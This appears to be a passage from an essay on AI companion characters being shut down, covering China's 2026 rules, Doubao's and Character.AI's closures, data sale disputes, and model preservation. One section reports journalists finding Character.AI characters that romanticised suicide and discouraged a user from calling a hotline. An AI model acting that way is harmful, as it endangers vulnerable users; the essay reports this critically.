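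Two experts told ABC News that harm to users in the United States, including a few suicides among young people, had influenced the Chinese regulators who made the rules. In April the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, had also reported harm to people's mental health and relationships. Many Chinese users suspect that the government also made the rules because it wants women to have more children and sees virtual boyfriends as competition, but the users quoted offer no evidence for this.

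China's rules do not ban companion characters. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists duties such as safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users, which would be unnecessary if companion services were banned. ByteDance also kept Maoxiang, an app devoted to AI characters, while closing the characters in its general assistant, Doubao. The law was therefore only part of the cause, and the companies chose to comply by closing their characters. 爱范儿 attributes Doubao's decision to product changes as well as pressure to comply. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, and ByteDance may have decided that one feature was not worth putting the whole assistant at risk.

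### The closures of July 2026

Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion characters on 15 July, the day the rules took effect, and Tencent closed companion services too. Doubao's users could no longer talk to their characters either, but they had until 15 October to save what was left. After that, they could not view or recover anything in Doubao. Sixth Tone describes the three months before the deadline as a period for moving characters to Maoxiang, but according to 爱范儿, users could not move a character complete with its memory. They could take screenshots or share the text of their chats, and then rebuild the character by hand.

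A 24-year-old postgraduate named Li had spent up to two years talking to Scaramouche, a character based on one from a video game, often for more than five hours a day. She told Sixth Tone that he had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. She understood why a company would obey the law, but thought the abrupt withdrawal disregarded what users had invested. ABC News interviewed Li Linlin, also 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye. The two reports may describe the same woman.

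Another user, Chen, had based her character on an ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice. She created it in November 2025, and by the shutdown they had exchanged more than 35,000 messages, roughly 140 a day. At first it let her say things she had kept to herself. Then talking to it became an addiction that made her cling to the past, and she began to value it more than her real memories of him. When Doubao closed it, she joined a users' rights group, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy elsewhere. Neither replacement felt the same, and she would gladly pay to have the original back.

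Chen's account supports both the regulators and the protesters. She had become dependent in much the way the rules describe, but the closure hurt her badly and evidently didn't end her dependence, since she spent money trying to recreate the character.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021, and investors valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehire its founders. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It still had about 12 million monthly users but was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Reuters figures cited by 爱范儿.

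That is a loss of about 67 to 75 cents per user each month. Even this small loss was hard to recover, because the most devoted users of a companion app also cost the most to serve, as 爱范儿 points out, and many of Character.AI's users were young people with little money. The company also faced lawsuits over harm to children. 爱范儿 thinks legal and regulatory costs were the real cause of its collapse, but *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's own filings describe the business as unsustainable even without those costs. It adds that the company had already made the product worse to save money, so some users had probably seen their characters change well before the bankruptcy.

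On the day of the filing, the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform would keep running during a court-supervised sale and would close if nobody made a suitable offer. Subscriptions and billing continued, users could export their data or delete their accounts, and the notice linked to resources for anyone who needed support.

Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, but the licence would not have kept the characters running. The first bidder for the platform itself was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected it. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder offered $10 million in cash, that Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret,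 and that the agreement put no limits on how the bidder could use the data.

The sale covered private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, as well as location data and the risk scores the company had given some users. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that Character.AI had promised not to sell this information. They asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive material.

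Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid that Character.AI values at more than $32 million. The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that existing users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories without interruption, and that the buyer will receive no accounts or data of users under 18. The court must still approve the sale. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

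Excluding minors meets only part of the states' objection, because the states also wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors. Someone who told a "therapist" character about self-harm at 15 and is now 19 has an adult's account, as does a 14-year-old who lied about their age. It is also unclear what will happen to a public character that a 16-year-old created and thousands of adults now talk to.

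Privacy and continuity are hard to reconcile here, because a character can't remember a user's divorce unless the new owner holds the conversation in which the user described it. Asking each adult whether to transfer or delete their chats would be fairer than transferring everyone's by default. People who had stopped using the app might never answer, but they would lose the least if the company deleted their chats.

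The characters may change even if the sale goes through. The cash price equals about three months of the company's recent losses, so the new owner will need to charge more or spend less. The obvious way to save money would be to switch to a cheaper model, which could change every character on the platform but leave their names and chat histories intact.

### Notice, choice and export compared

| | GPT-4o | Doubao's characters | Character.AI |
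|---|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | None in August 2025, about two weeks in 2026 | Three months to save text, after conversations had ended | Service still running during the sale |
| What users could save | Chats, which stayed in ChatGPT | Screenshots and shared text | Exported data |
| Where they could continue | With newer models in the same account | With a character rebuilt by hand in Maoxiang | In the same app, if the court approves the sale |
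| Restoration | Within days in August 2025 | None reported | Not needed so far |

Doubao's notice was nominally the longest, but its users couldn't spend those months with their characters. Two weeks with GPT-4o in 2026 may have been more useful to someone who wanted to say goodbye. Banks interviewed 58 Soulmate users around the time the app closed, and 爱范儿 describes what some of them did before it closed. Some withdrew from their companion in advance, while others explained to it what was about to happen. Some planned a last scene of sitting together on a sofa, holding hands until the servers shut down. These accounts show that people use notice when they have it, but not that it shortened their grief.

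OpenAI could restore GPT-4o because it still had the model, the money to run it and the legal freedom to do so. ByteDance had the money and presumably the technology, but bringing back the same characters might have broken the new rules. When a company goes bankrupt and closes, protesting users have nobody left to persuade.

Support was the easiest thing for companies to offer. Character.AI linked to a page of resources, which was a small gesture but acknowledged that the news might upset people. Chen Yu, who studies AI companionship at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Sixth Tone that users can recover only when others acknowledge their distress. This is her opinion rather than a measured result, but it fits the isolation that Butterworth described after losing Lily Rose on Replika.

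### Why a chat log does not preserve a character

A log of what a character said doesn't show how the character would answer the next message, because it contains none of the layers that produced the replies, and many different systems could have written the same text.

Suppose Li gives her whole log to another service and tells the new Scaramouche that she has failed an exam. The old one might have mocked the examiners and then quietly cheered her up. A more cautious model given the same log might copy his haughty tone for one sentence and then recommend student counselling. The second reply would be consistent with the log, but Li would know at once that this wasn't the same character.

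A long chat log makes this harder. If the new service adds 2,000 words of old conversation to each prompt, the model gets less than 0.3% of a 700,000-word log at a time. What the character seems to remember then depends on how the service picks those passages. A search for "exam" might find a conversation about a friend's exam and miss the one from the night Li nearly gave up her degree.

A log is still worth saving, because fine-tuning a model on 700,000 words of one character's conversations would probably reproduce the voice much better than a short description could. Someone could test the copy by sending the same new messages to it and the original, then asking the user which reply came from which. A user who was right only half the time couldn't tell them apart. This test needs the original to be running, so Doubao's users could no longer do it by 15 July.

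Even a perfect result would not help some people. The user who thought Rui existed only in GPT-4o was making a judgement about identity, which comparing replies cannot settle.

### Promises to preserve retired models

Keeping the model solves more of the problem than keeping the log. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed about future models. Its reasons included users who value a particular model, research on past models, and the possibility that the models' welfare matters.

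This is better than deleting the weights because it makes a retirement reversible. But Anthropic did not promise that users could keep talking to the old models, and it said that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. For a user, a stored model that nobody can use is not much better than a deleted one. Bringing back a companion would also require the service's old instructions, memories and filters, as well as the weights.

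The promise also lasts only as long as the company does, so it would not cover a case like Character.AI's, where the models' best protection has been that someone wanted to buy them. A company could instead deposit its weights and software with an independent body, or publish them so that users could run their characters themselves. Publishing them would make a character very hard to take away, but it would also prevent anyone from withdrawing a model that proved dangerous.

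### Continued access and evidence of harm

The case against keeping these characters available is strongest for children. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, accusing it of causing his death. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the case was settled, so no court decided whether the conversations were to blame. Other families brought similar lawsuits.

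Journalists' tests of Character.AI provide evidence that doesn't depend on the outcome of any lawsuit. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls that Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide on the platform, which accepted users from the age of 13. The characters were described as offering help with prevention, but they romanticised suicide in conversation. One responded as if offended when the reporters said they wanted help from humans, and discouraged them from calling a hotline. The reporters were looking for harmful responses, so their tests don't measure how often children encountered them, but they do show that the safeguards failed badly.

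Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that in 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Some of those teenagers must have lost characters they were fond of. The decision still looks right, and should have come earlier, because the possible harm was serious and the company had not shown it could prevent it.

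For adults the evidence is more mixed. 爱范儿 describes a 2026 survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, 237 of whom also donated their conversations. Those who used the app mainly for company, used it heavily and disclosed a lot tended to have lower well-being, especially if they had few people around them. But lonely people may be more likely to want a companion, and the survey can't separate this from harm caused by the app. Closing a companion app on this evidence might take comfort away from the people who have the least of it.

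Dependence is also a poor reason to end a character suddenly, because a sudden ending hurts dependent users most. If a character encourages suicide, the operator should stop it immediately. If the problem is that someone talks to a harmless character for five hours a day, the operator could first stop people from creating new characters, then shorten the daily limit over some weeks and announce the last day well in advance. Nobody seems to have tested whether a gradual ending would be easier on users than closing everything at once, and it would prolong a habit that regulators consider harmful.

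Shutting down gradually also costs money. At Character.AI's recent rate of loss, three more months of service would cost $24 million to $27 million, about as much as the cash its buyer has offered for the whole platform. A company in that position can't pay for a long shutdown period unless it set the money aside earlier.

Attachment can also make a necessary change harder to carry out. OpenAI reversed GPT-4o's removal within days because users protested. If OpenAI had removed the model because of a safety problem, the same protests would have pushed it to restore an unsafe model.
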